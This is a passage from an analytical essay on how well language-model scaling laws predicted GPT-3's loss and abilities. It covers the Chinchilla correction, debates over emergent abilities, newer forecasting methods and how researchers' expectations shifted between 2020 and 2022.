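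The scaling laws could not hold forever, because loss must level off before it reaches zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening, but their own formulas eventually contradict each other. If data grows with compute (*C*) only as *C*^0.27, the lowest loss the data allows falls as *C*^(−0.026), while the law for compute has loss falling as *C*^(−0.050). Eventually the law for compute predicts a lower loss than the law for data permits. Kaplan and colleagues put that point at very roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, compared with the 3,640 later used to train GPT-3, and warned that it could be ten times higher or lower.

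### What the law predicted for GPT-3

GPT-2 stood at the top of the range that Kaplan and colleagues had tested, and GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters. The law for parameters gives

*L*(GPT-3) / *L*(GPT-2) = 117^(−0.076) ≈ 0.70

so the loss should fall by about 30 percent. The formula puts GPT-2 at 2.30 and GPT-3 at 1.60, which cuts perplexity from 10 to 5. That would be a large improvement in prediction, but it assumes unlimited data and training. The law for compute, which allows for a limited budget, gives a loss of about 1.76 for GPT-3 instead.

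Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text older than the modern internet, offers a rough check on the scaling laws. GPT-3's perplexity on it was 20.5, compared with GPT-2's 35.8, which is a fall in loss of about 16 percent. Part of the shortfall against the scaling-law prediction is to be expected, because models have higher loss on text unlike their training data, and this penalty stays roughly constant as they grow.

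### GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* in May 2020. They trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The design was the same as GPT-2's, except for a change that reduced computation in some layers. The training text was mostly filtered web pages, with books and Wikipedia added.

Loss followed a power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute beyond the earlier results, with at most a slight departure from the predicted line. This was a true forecast, because OpenAI published the line in January 2020 and the results for the larger models in May.

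Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3's abilities in three ways: with only a description of the task, with one worked example in the prompt, or with as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100. In no case did they train the model further. They compared the results with the best earlier systems, most of which had trained on thousands of labeled examples of the task:

| Test | Best earlier result | No examples | One example | Many examples |
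|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.0% | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 60.5% | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 44.7% | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 36.6% | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 91.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 87.7% |
| HellaSwag (choosing what happens next) | 85.6% | 78.9% | 78.1% | 79.3% |

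The earlier results on the factual questions come from systems that also had to answer from memory. GPT-3 set records on two of these six tests and scored below specialized systems on the other four. It also did badly on some reading comprehension tests and on a deliberately difficult test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. But GPT-2 had scored about 4 percent on Natural Questions fifteen months earlier.

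A bug in OpenAI's filter left some of the test questions in the training text. These included a significant minority of LAMBADA, but Brown and colleagues found that the overlap made almost no difference to the score.

### What OpenAI forecast and what it discovered

No scaling law predicted the scores in that table. OpenAI could predict loss numerically in advance, but had only a hunch that few-shot learning, or learning from examples in the prompt, would also improve with scale. Brown and colleagues thought this "plausible" because a model absorbs many skills as it learns to predict text, and they trained GPT-3 to test it.

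GPT-3's results on LAMBADA would have been hard to guess from small models. Giving examples in a fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points but raised GPT-3's by 10. A researcher who had tried the method only on a small model would have dropped it. Accuracy on arithmetic rose even more abruptly with model size. GPT-3 got about 80 percent of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10 percent.

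Users discovered other abilities by experimenting. *The Scaling Hypothesis* mentions JavaScript tutorials written by GPT-3 that mostly worked. Branwen thought no one would have expected this from GPT-3's scores on Penn Treebank or LAMBADA. The few-shot results might have suggested it, but only to a reader who already thought few-shot learning important. Participants in a workshop held after GPT-3's release found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

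Some informed people had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same benchmarks. Before GPT-3, the best scores on LAMBADA had come from a model with 8 billion parameters and then from a Microsoft model with 17 billion, and doubling the size had improved the score by only 1.5 percent. A 2020 paper by Yonatan Bisk and others, quoted by Brown and colleagues, concluded from this that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward." That was a fair reading of the published scores, but a version of GPT-3 with only 2.7 billion parameters beat the Microsoft model when its prompt included examples. Part of the apparent slowdown therefore came from how researchers tested their models, and other laboratories probably had models large enough to show this before May 2020.

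### The price of another hundredfold

In July 2020 Andy Jones, whose post on the AI overhang introduced the term above, argued that companies could already afford a model 100 times larger than GPT-3. The usual estimate of $5 million for GPT-3's compute assumed Nvidia chips that cost $10,000 each and lasted a year, or about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. Jones added perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending around $20 billion a year on research and a similar amount on buildings and equipment. With those budgets, spending $1 billion on another hundredfold increase was immediately plausible, and Waymo was already raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from the market.

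Cheaper chips might also lower the price, in theory to $25 per petaflop/s-day, which would have put the cost of GPT-3's compute at about $91,000. Jones doubted that anyone could get near this figure, since GPT-3 would otherwise have appeared much sooner.

One objection was that these estimates cover a single training run, and researchers normally need several. But OpenAI seems to have trained the largest model only once, and when it discovered the bug in its filter, it decided that retraining GPT-3 would cost too much. Scaling laws make a single attempt less risky, because engineers can settle most of the details on small models first. A more serious difficulty was that a hundredfold increase in compute meant about 364,000 petaflop/s-days, far beyond the point where Kaplan's laws contradicted each other. Jones could show that companies had the money, but nobody could confidently predict what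 loss such a model would reach, let alone what abilities it would have.

Jones expected GPT-3 to set off projects of that size within months. Nine months later none had appeared, and Jones conceded that events had fallen well short of those fears. Persuading the people who controlled the budgets had proved much harder than expected.

### The Chinchilla correction

Anyone who had followed Kaplan's advice in spending the $1 billion would have spent much of it badly. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported training more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute. With 100 times the compute, a developer following Kaplan's rule would use 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much data, while one following Hoffmann's would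 use about 10 times as much of each.

DeepMind tested this with a model called Chinchilla. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same amount of compute, but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than Gopher on almost every task, and scored 67.5 percent to Gopher's 60 on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the compute used for GPT-3 would have produced a better model with about 50 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens.

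Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss has the same form as the one Rosenfeld and colleagues published in 2019, with one term for model size, one for data and a floor. By Hoffmann's figures, GPT-3's limited data added about 0.25 to its loss, and its limited size only about 0.06. Hoffmann's team attributed Kaplan's overemphasis on model size to training settings that had made short training runs look worse than they needed to be. In 2024 Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced most of it to Kaplan not counting the parameters that represent individual words, which make up a large share of a small model.

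The mistake lasted two years, and it led developers to build models that were larger and more expensive to run than they needed to be. It did not support the people who had doubted that loss would keep falling, because a better balance of model size and data achieved a lower loss for the same money than Kaplan's laws had suggested. The most careful forecast available in 2020 was reliable about the direction and approximate rate of improvement, but wrong about how to divide spending between model size and data.

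### From a 2 percent chance to a reasonable bet

The illustrative investor of 2018 put the chances of lower loss, useful abilities and a large profit at 80, 25 and 10 percent. That gave a 2 percent chance of all three, below the 5 percent the bet required. By July 2020 the investor could reasonably have raised the estimate for lower loss to 95 percent, because loss had followed a published trend line for two more orders of magnitude of compute. There was still hardly any evidence about profit, so the investor would have kept that estimate at 10 percent.

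The decision depended on the chance of useful abilities. At 60 percent, the combined probability is 5.7 percent and the investor should accept, while at 50 percent it is 4.75 percent and the investor should refuse. GPT-3's few-shot results justified a large increase from 25 percent, but two careful people could still have reached different decisions, depending on whether they gave more weight to its 71 percent on TriviaQA or its 30 percent on Natural Questions.

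Most of this evidence was new, but Google could have had some of it two years earlier. Kaplan's experiments used the Transformer, which Google had designed, and needed no model larger than GPT-2. They would have let the company forecast a model's loss, but not what a model with that loss could do.

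## Whether lower loss could be translated into useful abilities

By July 2020 the case for a $1 billion language model depended mainly on the second link, from lower loss to useful abilities. In November 2021, people who had studied GPT-3 closely still disagreed about whether anybody could have predicted its abilities from its loss. They discussed this below a debate on the pace of AI progress that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) had just published.

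### The argument over GPT-3

Matthew Barnett, who wrote questions for the forecasting site Metaculus, had graphed language models' results on Penn Treebank over the years. He found GPT-3 ahead of the trend, but only by about one or two years of ordinary progress. He concluded that a competent observer extending such trends in 2018 would have found the result fairly predictable. At first he attributed much of the excitement about GPT-3 to OpenAI's marketing, though he soon withdrew the word "marketing".

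Branwen answered that OpenAI had posted a paper about GPT-3 and had not even tweeted it. Branwen's larger objection was that Barnett had predicted the wrong thing. Branwen measured loss in bits per character and pointed out that the scores alone don't show why a model at 0.80 is useful when one at 0.90 is mostly useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. Branwen invented a conversation between a skeptic and a forecaster who has extrapolated the trend in loss. The skeptic asks at what size few-shot learning will appear, which abilities will come next, how much money another small drop in loss would bring in, and how low loss must go before a company can support itself by selling access to the model. The forecaster knows only how low the loss will go and how much GPU time that will take.

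Branwen also asked for the name of anyone who had said in 2018 that a model with 1.5 billion parameters would behave like GPT-2, and that one about ten times larger would learn from examples in its prompt. Barnett named no one, and replied that this was a far more specific demand than predicting a score and that people rarely write down specific forecasts about anything. His reply is a good answer to the charge that events had refuted him, since nobody on his side had forecast that GPT-3's abilities would not appear, but it does little to defend the claim that those abilities were predictable. Another participant pointed out that working out a model's abilities from its size would have been an enormously valuable skill, so if nobody tried, it was probably too hard. But the participant allowed that OpenAI had made a kind of forecast by betting heavily that abilities in general would improve.

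Christiano thought Branwen was attacking a position that few people held. He wrote that forecasters usually extrapolate scores on the tasks they care about, not only perplexity. He agreed that people were surprised by how capable GPT-3 was, but he thought the pessimists had relied on weak arguments when they predicted that the trends would break, and the trends had continued. He was happy to make predictions about benchmarks or revenue.

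Yudkowsky did not dispute that some smooth line runs underneath every jump, but he thought it was hard to know beforehand which line mattered and where on it the important events would fall. Somebody who had watched AI develop on a few other planets could use the loss curve to predict when each ability would arrive, but we have seen it happen only once. He wrote that finding the right milestone in advance is much harder than picking it out "in your rearview mirror". Hindsight bias could affect how people read Barnett's graph in the same way. Anyone looking back from GPT-3 can choose Penn Treebank from among many measures, and can see that models became interesting at the point one or two years further along the line. Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet on which their views differed, but they eventually agreed on one about a mathematics olympiad.

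One participant defended the straight lines by comparing them with the falling price of transistors. Nobody could have predicted the iPhone from a graph of transistor density, but people who trusted the graph were right to expect something big, and an investor could act on that without naming the product. However, chipmakers had paying customers at every stage, and each improvement helped pay for the next. In 2018 nobody knew how far a language model's loss would have to fall before the model earned any money.

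### Extending task scores

Barnett's best example from before GPT-3 was Meena, a chatbot that Google described in January 2020. Human raters judged whether its replies made sense and whether they were specific to the conversation. Across versions of the chatbot, the average of the two ratings rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. So lower loss came with at least one improvement that ordinary people could recognize. But Google had built these models for conversation and was testing them on it, so the result could not show whether lower loss would give a model new abilities.

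Lukas Finnveden tested Christiano's approach more broadly in his 2020 post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. OpenAI had published the scores of GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions on tasks in 11 categories. Finnveden rescaled the scores so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best achievable result, and plotted them against each model's loss. In most categories, scores rose at similar rates along fairly straight lines as loss fell, and GPT-3's scores were close to the trend from the smaller models. Branwen later wrote that even averaging the scores of many tasks barely gives a recognizable curve, which is hard to reconcile with these graphs.

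Three categories did not fit. Scores on arithmetic and on unscrambling the letters of words did not improve among the smaller models, then rose very fast. Scores on a deliberately tricky reasoning test had only begun to rise at GPT-3's size. Finnveden suspected that arithmetic and unscrambling were narrow tasks that become easy once a model learns the method. Arithmetic also had ten tests, more than any other category, so its sudden rise made the improvement in average performance look more abrupt in OpenAI's graph than it did when each category counted equally.

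Finnveden then extended the curves, and in April 2022 could compare them with Google's new model PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. According to *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, PaLM's average score was on trend. Its scores on common sense and reading tasks were also on trend, while a standard set of language tests was above it, and factual questions and two other categories were below. When Finnveden added GPT-4 in 2023, only four of the old tests were available. One score was higher than predicted, two were lower, and one was about right, and the average was again on trend.

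Finnveden's forecasts are the strongest evidence for Christiano because they came before the results, but they are weaker than they look. Finnveden called the weighting of the categories arbitrary, and thought PaLM should have beaten the trend because Google had also improved its methods. Before adding GPT-4, Finnveden had to redraw the horizontal axis because the Chinchilla results had changed the estimate of how much compute a given loss required. More importantly for 2018, the method requires existing results from a series of models on the same tests, and OpenAI didn't publish its first such series, the four sizes of GPT-2, until February 2019.

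### Abilities that appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases like GPT-3's arithmetic and called them emergent abilities, meaning abilities absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. In a typical case, models score no better than chance up to a certain size and well above chance after that. Their examples included judging logical arguments and recognizing figures of speech. Several later works contrast this pattern with the steady fall in loss. One of them, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), notes that emergent abilities surprised even the models' designers.

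Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose that the model gets each token right with probability *p* and that its errors are independent. It then gets a whole ten-token answer right with probability *p*¹⁰, and a 100-token answer with probability *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Accuracy on each token | Ten-token answer entirely right | 100-token answer entirely right |
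|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Almost never |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When a model's accuracy on each token rises from 80 to 95 percent, its score on ten-token answers rises from 11 to 60 percent if only perfect answers get credit. A researcher who counts correct tokens instead sees a modest improvement. On longer answers, the all-or-nothing score stays near zero until accuracy on each token is higher.

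The same arithmetic connects the score to the loss. If the model gives each correct token probability *p* and picks its tokens according to those probabilities, its loss on the answer is *L* = −ln *p*, and the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is entirely right is

*P* = e^(−*nL*)

An accuracy of 80 percent corresponds to a loss of 0.22, and an accuracy of 95 percent to a loss of 0.05. A forecaster who knew how loss on the answers was falling could therefore have calculated when the strict score would rise sharply. But the scaling laws of 2020 described average loss over all kinds of text. Answers to sums make up so little of the internet that a model could get much better at them without visibly changing the average.

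Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe how Schaeffer's team checked the explanation. When the team rescored the GPT models' arithmetic by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens would have to change to make an answer right, the sudden jumps disappeared. The team also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a harsher score. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found a milder version of the same effect in three models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on individual tasks varied widely, especially in the smallest model, while a measure based on the probabilities the models gave to the text followed a smoother curve.

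Emergent abilities may still have been hard to predict, because the harsh score may be the one that matters to customers. A bookkeeper gains nothing from a total with nine digits right out of ten, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. Yudkowsky made this argument in the 2021 debate, saying that some step in a process is always continuous but its effects can still arrive all at once. His example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The first version plainly led to the second, but only the second was good enough to begin replacing other ways of finding those shapes. Schaeffer's team showed that there was a smooth line to extend, but a company would still have needed to know where on that line customers would start to pay.

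The threshold is lower for some uses than for others. People can correct a draft letter or ignore a bad suggestion from autocomplete, so a model that is often wrong can still save them time. If customers differ enough in how many errors they tolerate, total demand may grow smoothly even though each customer either buys or doesn't. This favors Christiano's expectation about revenue in the long run, but does not help much in predicting the first sale.

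The choice of score also does not explain every jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used ten versions of a language model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The versions differed in their random starting values. Earlier work had found that, depending on those values, models of the same size either solve many tasks reliably or fail them completely, and that larger models succeed more often. In the new experiments, the ability appeared abruptly during training, when the network learned to connect the words that the task depends on. A laboratory that trains one model of each size may therefore see a jump, or miss an ability, partly by luck.

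### A hypothesis that no result could refute

The philosophers of science Rushing and Gomez-Lavin divide the scaling hypothesis into a weak and a strong form. The weak form holds that loss falls as a power law as compute grows. The strong form adds that new abilities will unexpectedly emerge as loss falls. Anyone who claims that scaling leads to general intelligence needs to assume something like the strong form, though that claim is not quite the same as either form.

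They argue that only the weak form can be proved wrong, which would happen if loss stopped falling as compute grew. But they consider it uninteresting by itself, because nobody would care about loss if it had no connection with what models can do. The strong form matters more, but it does not specify which abilities will appear or at what size. If a larger model can do nothing new, a believer can always reply that it is still too small.

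The objection is fair against anyone who treats unpredictability as part of the theory, but it does not apply to a forecaster who names a test, a score and an amount of compute, as Finnveden did. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly recommend that researchers register their predictions before an experiment and use several kinds of score. They also doubt that existing tests measure what people hope they do. People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, which is a reason to think the tests measure something real, but a language model's result on such a test may not mean the same thing.

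Their argument also limits how much credit early believers deserve. Someone who said in 2018 that larger models would develop surprising abilities would have been right whether those abilities turned out to be arithmetic, poetry or chess. Such a vague prediction was much more likely to come true than a specific one, but much less useful to a company deciding what to build.

### Forecasting abilities with today's methods

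Researchers in 2025 and 2026 had far more models and data than anyone had in 2018, and many tried to use small models to predict how larger ones would perform on downstream tasks. Their success rate is a rough upper limit on how well an investor could have predicted this earlier.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined an earlier study's results on 46 tasks, many of them in common use. They checked whether scores improved linearly with a simple transformation of the loss, a pattern forecasters would hope to extrapolate. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, showed this pattern. On the other 28, scores were too noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse with scale or jumped suddenly.

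Small changes in the setup could also reverse a conclusion. On one conversational question-answering test, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages. When they measured it on computer code, the order flipped. A common sense test showed no consistent trend in one study but a clean one in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. The 39 percent comes from one earlier project, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may raise it. Some of the failures may also have occurred because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. On one reading test, the trend became visible only with a wider range.

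Researchers at Apple were more successful. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted this formula to each of 12 benchmarks:

−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

*Q* is accuracy adjusted for lucky guesses, *C* is compute, and *A* and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose *Q* is 10 percent and α is 0.3, so that ten times the compute halves the left side of the formula. *Q* then rises to about 32 percent with ten times the compute, 56 percent with a hundred times and 75 percent with a thousand times. The formula can describe slow progress, then a fast rise, then a leveling off, with no sudden jump.

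The predictions were off by an average of two percentage points for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any used in the fit. The worst error was 5.6 points, on grade-school mathematics problems. Krajewski and colleagues also tried the two-step method at issue in the argument over GPT-3, which predicts a form of loss from compute and then accuracy from that loss. Its errors were about three times as large because mistakes in the first step grew in the second.

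Krajewski and colleagues' method has two conditions that would have been hard to meet in 2018. It works only once models score clearly above chance, so they left out results less than five points above chance. It also holds only for a fixed mixture of training data. When they trained models on web text without the usual code and mathematics, scores on programming and mathematics stayed at chance. A factor of 6.7 is also small compared with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

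### When small models score nothing

The hardest case is a task on which every affordable model fails. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get information from such models by giving them help. In one version they put the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. In another they showed the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger "teacher" model influenced the choice of each token. More help raised accuracy smoothly, much as more compute did, so they could fit both together:

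accuracy ≈ σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃)

Here *C* is the logarithm of compute or of model size, *H* is the amount of help, the β's are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The full formula also allows for a floor and a ceiling. Results from small models given a lot of help show the shape of the curve, and setting *H* to zero gives a forecast for a larger model without help.

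Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the accuracy of a model trained with 10²³, about a third of GPT-3's compute, to within 3 percentage points. The larger model solved 25.9 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and an ordinary fit to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, help reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, an ordinary fit to two small models predicted a score near 100 percent for a larger model that scored 12 percent.

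A forecaster in 2018 could not have reproduced the best of these results, because the teacher was Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that was better at the task than the small models. The other two kinds of help need only worked solutions, but over long extrapolations one gave forecasts that were much too low and the other much too high, so van Adrichem and colleagues had to average them. Luck in training mattered too. With one small model at each level of compute instead of several, the teacher method's average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The researchers could also see which formula worked because all the models they forecast already existed, whereas someone deciding whether to pay for a new model has to choose a formula before seeing the result.

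### Whether loss determines ability

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 models with between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters by their loss on ordinary web text. They compared this ranking with the models' ranking on six difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming. The average correlation was only 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They then measured how well each model predicted solutions that three strong models had written to the test problems, giving some tokens more weight than others. Combining these measures raised the correlation to 0.81 on tests they had not used to choose the combination.

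However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. The two results are compatible because the 18 models came from six families, whose developers trained them on different text and then refined them in different ways.

Barnett and Branwen could each claim support from this. If the training data stays the same, loss determines what a model can do, so a graph of loss is more than numerology. But Lourie, Cho and colleagues add that those abilities may still be hard to know in advance. Someone who has already trained a model with a given loss can predict that another such model will have the same abilities, but this method doesn't work for a loss that no model has yet reached. GPT-3's developers were in that position, which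 is why Yudkowsky made his remark about other planets.

Even within a single training run, loss is easier to forecast than task performance. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave forecasters the first fifth of each of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. On a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect, the best language models scored 0.66 on loss curves but only 0.43 on reinforcement learning reward curves, which record how well a model is doing at its task. A standard curve-fitting program scored 0.62 on loss and 0.13 on reward. No method could reliably identify the runs that would fail.

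### What an investor could have predicted in 2018

If researchers with dozens of comparable models and a named task still often get this step wrong, nobody in 2018 can be blamed for failing to predict GPT-3's particular abilities. Laboratories did not yet routinely measure few-shot learning, so there was no trend to extrapolate. The illustrative investor, who put the chance of lower loss at 80 percent and the chance of a large profit at 10 percent, would have needed to put the chance of useful abilities at 62.5 percent or more to justify spending $1 billion. It is hard to find evidence from 2018 for that much confidence.

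The investor had some relevant evidence. Broad averages have been easier to predict than single abilities, and BERT's scores on several language tasks had risen steadily with its size after a little training on each task. Google could have extrapolated those scores, as Christiano recommends, to make a respectable case for building a larger model to improve its search engine. It would not have included models that write programs or hold conversations in that case, and would have predicted a much smaller return than the one that came.

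Branwen's position in the 2021 argument weakens Branwen's complaint that companies had neglected scaling. If nobody could say what a lower loss would be good for, an executive could reasonably ask what the money would buy. A more modest version of the complaint still holds, because investors often back projects without knowing exactly what will come of them, though they usually pay for a small trial first.

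But such trials are less reliable when abilities appear suddenly. If an ability appears only in very large models, the trial model will lack it, and the investor will wrongly give up. The illustrative investor's $10 million test was worth about $100 million on average when it passed 80 percent of true successes and 20 percent of failures. If it passed only half of the true successes and still passed 20 percent of failures, the investor would lose about $16 million on average and would do better to keep the money.

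Poor technique could also hide the link between scale and loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a reliable scaling law for loss. The law was clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. A laboratory in 2018 that trained a few small models carelessly could have concluded in good faith that size did not help much.

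Researchers could have run a better test by recording the probability that each model gave to every token of a correct answer, and looking for improvement long before any answer was entirely right. This needed no new hardware, since language models already calculate those probabilities. But Schaeffer's team did not explain why this measurement mattered until 2023, and in 2026 Patel and colleagues were still working out which tokens to count.

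## 2020 to 2022: what researchers and forecasters expected

ChatGPT's success has probably changed what people remember expecting from language models, so statements made before its release on November 30, 2022, are better evidence of what they expected than later ones. Many such statements survive from the two and a half years after GPT-3 appeared, and some include numbers.

### GPT-3's reception

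The blogger nostalgebraist reviewed GPT-3 within days of its release in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020). nostalgebraist worked in machine learning, had written a lot about GPT-2 and ran a chatbot based on it, so the disappointment did not come from a general dislike of language models. The main complaint was that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2". GPT-2 had arguably been a fundamental advance in 2019, when people did not know what a much larger Transformer could do. By 2020 everybody knew, as other laboratories had already built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, and OpenAI had taken another large step in the same direction.

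nostalgebraist also doubted that few-shot learning was really learning. On SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language tests, GPT-3 did better with one example in its prompt than with none, but further examples hardly helped. For arithmetic, OpenAI put 50 solved problems in the prompt, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could tell the model that the first 49 had not. OpenAI had said little about one of the results that most impressed the blogger. When the prompt defined an invented word such as "farduddle", GPT-3 used it sensibly in a sentence, and it succeeded in all six attempts.

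In the comments on the post, nostalgebraist added that, in practice, an engineer who spent a few days preparing labeled examples would usually get better results than any prompt could give, with far less compute. OpenAI's graphs showed that performance was mostly flat by 175 billion parameters on at least five of six reading comprehension tests, where GPT-3 seemed unlikely ever to catch up with specially trained systems. On other tests, including many translation tests, scores were still rising.

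One commenter accused nostalgebraist of hindsight bias, asking what the blogger would have predicted for a 175-billion-parameter model before seeing the results. nostalgebraist answered that existing trends pointed to lower loss, similar gains on downstream tasks, and a continued large lead for specially trained models. GPT-3's results matched all three, but nostalgebraist had already read them and was no more likely than Fischhoff's students to set aside a known outcome. However, the trends had been published before May 2020, so other people could check nostalgebraist's claim against them.

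Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, agreed that GPT-3 had confirmed an earlier prediction but thought this made it important. OpenAI had predicted that a larger version of GPT-2 would have more impressive and more general abilities, then built one and was right. Kokotajlo's reading is the better one for an investor deciding whether to pay for the next model. A result can be too predictable to interest a researcher and still make the forecast behind that model more trustworthy.

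Branwen believed in scaling far more strongly than nostalgebraist did, yet found GPT-3 more surprising. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen had expected the gains to fade by about 100 billion parameters because six large models from 2018 to 2020, including Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had been disappointing. Branwen also knew the scaling-law papers, which predicted no such fading, but gave them less weight. Hindsight bias tends to make believers in scaling remember having expected more, so Branwen's admission of having expected less is fairly good evidence of what Branwen thought at the time.

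Branwen also misjudged how companies would respond. In the essay, Branwen called it unlikely that many organizations would change their research plans because of GPT-3, let alone start an "arms race". Jones, writing in the same year, expected rival projects within months. DeepMind and Google did announce larger models than GPT-3, but later than Jones expected, in December 2021 and April 2022.

### The 2021 case against further scaling

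In July 2021 nostalgebraist drafted a longer argument, *larger language models may disappoint you*, and published it unfinished that November (nost, 2021). It begins with the best case for scaling, in which loss keeps falling as companies add compute and data, perhaps all the way to the floor set by the randomness of text. A model at that floor would have a large share of all human abilities, because nobody can perfectly predict the next line of an advanced mathematics textbook without knowing the mathematics. In this best case, each affordable drop in loss also makes models noticeably smarter.

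The blogger accepted everything except the last claim. The scaling laws matter a great deal if a model needs ten times the compute to become noticeably smarter, but they are only a curiosity if it needs 10¹⁰⁰ times as much. The loss curve doesn't show which is true, so the case for scaling depended on whether GPT-3 was really smarter than GPT-2.

The blogger thought that prompts were a poor way to measure a language model's ability. A mouse that wants the food at the end of a maze will use whatever ability it has to get there, but a language model only continues a text, and the people who wrote its training text often made mistakes. A prompt also tests both whether the model can tell which task the user means and whether it can do that task. Larger models improve at both, so a rising score may exaggerate how much better they have become at the task itself. On most of OpenAI's tests, GPT-3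 did about as well when prompted as the largest BERT did after ordinary training on labeled examples, although GPT-3 was 500 times larger. The blogger wrote in the draft that no one knew whether prompts failed to reveal most of GPT-3's ability or the 500-fold increase in size had improved the model very little.

By November the blogger had withdrawn the words "no one knows". In March 2021 other researchers had published a way of tuning prompts automatically that brought GPT models level with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. So there was already evidence that ordinary prompts understated what GPT models could do, and the blogger, one of the best-informed skeptics, had missed it. But the blogger still knew of no such test on a model as large as GPT-3, so it remained unclear how much the extra size had improved performance.

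nost predicted that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate nearly all the routine language work that anyone could imagine giving to GPT-3, and people would make wonderful things with them. But they would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and little would come of it. The prediction about reasoning was in trouble within a year, when a Google model solved half of a set of competition mathematics problems. The prediction about routine work was much better, and an investor who believed only that part would still have had a strong reason to fund a larger model. Doubting that scaling leads to general intelligence did not require anybody to doubt that it would make money.

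### From scoffing to "boringly obvious"

In May 2022, two years after GPT-3, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Branwen, 2022) described how opinion had changed. At first, researchers scoffed at the waste of training a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. Half a year later, samples of GPT-3's writing had been impressing people for months, its paper had won an award, and researchers were hurrying to say they had expected it all along. By 2022, Branwen wrote, people found it "boringly obvious" that larger models did better and dismissed the work as mere engineering.

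Branwen describes a perfect case of hindsight bias, but he is a partisan who was writing quickly for a Reddit discussion. He names none of the researchers who supposedly changed their story. His named example of the early scoffing is a review from the first week, in which nostalgebraist already called GPT-3 an unsurprising continuation of a known trend. Some of the people Branwen heard calling the result obvious in 2022 may also have thought so from the start.

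Branwen's account of personal mistakes is more convincing. Rereading notes on old papers, Branwen recalled being very interested in automated architecture search, one of the main rivals for compute in 2018, and concluded that it had been a waste compared with simply enlarging a standard model. Branwen found it more painful to reread papers that had the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data, but too little compute to make it work. Researchers who made small adjustments to an older design got better results. Someone who watched that happen in 2017 would reasonably have concluded that small adjustments were the better bet.

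In the same essay, Branwen called scaling "still a minority paradigm" and reported that most researchers were uninterested in it or hostile to it. He added that many of the opponents wrongly believed they were a powerless minority.

### The NLP Community Metasurvey

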